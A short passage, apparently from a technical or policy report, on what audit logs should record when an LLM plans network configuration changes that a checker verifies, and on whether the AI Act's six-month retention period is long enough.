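A useful log would record the operator's request, the network state, the versions of the planner and the checker, the verdict, the exact commands sent and the settings read back afterwards. It could also include the LLM's explanation, but investigators should not treat that as proof of why the LLM chose the plan. TR 5469 similarly notes that an explanation of a neural network may leave out the part that caused a decision. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. That may be too short for a plan that installs a rule for the winter, because the first dangerous combination of traffic and weather could occur after the operator has deleted the record of who approved the plan.
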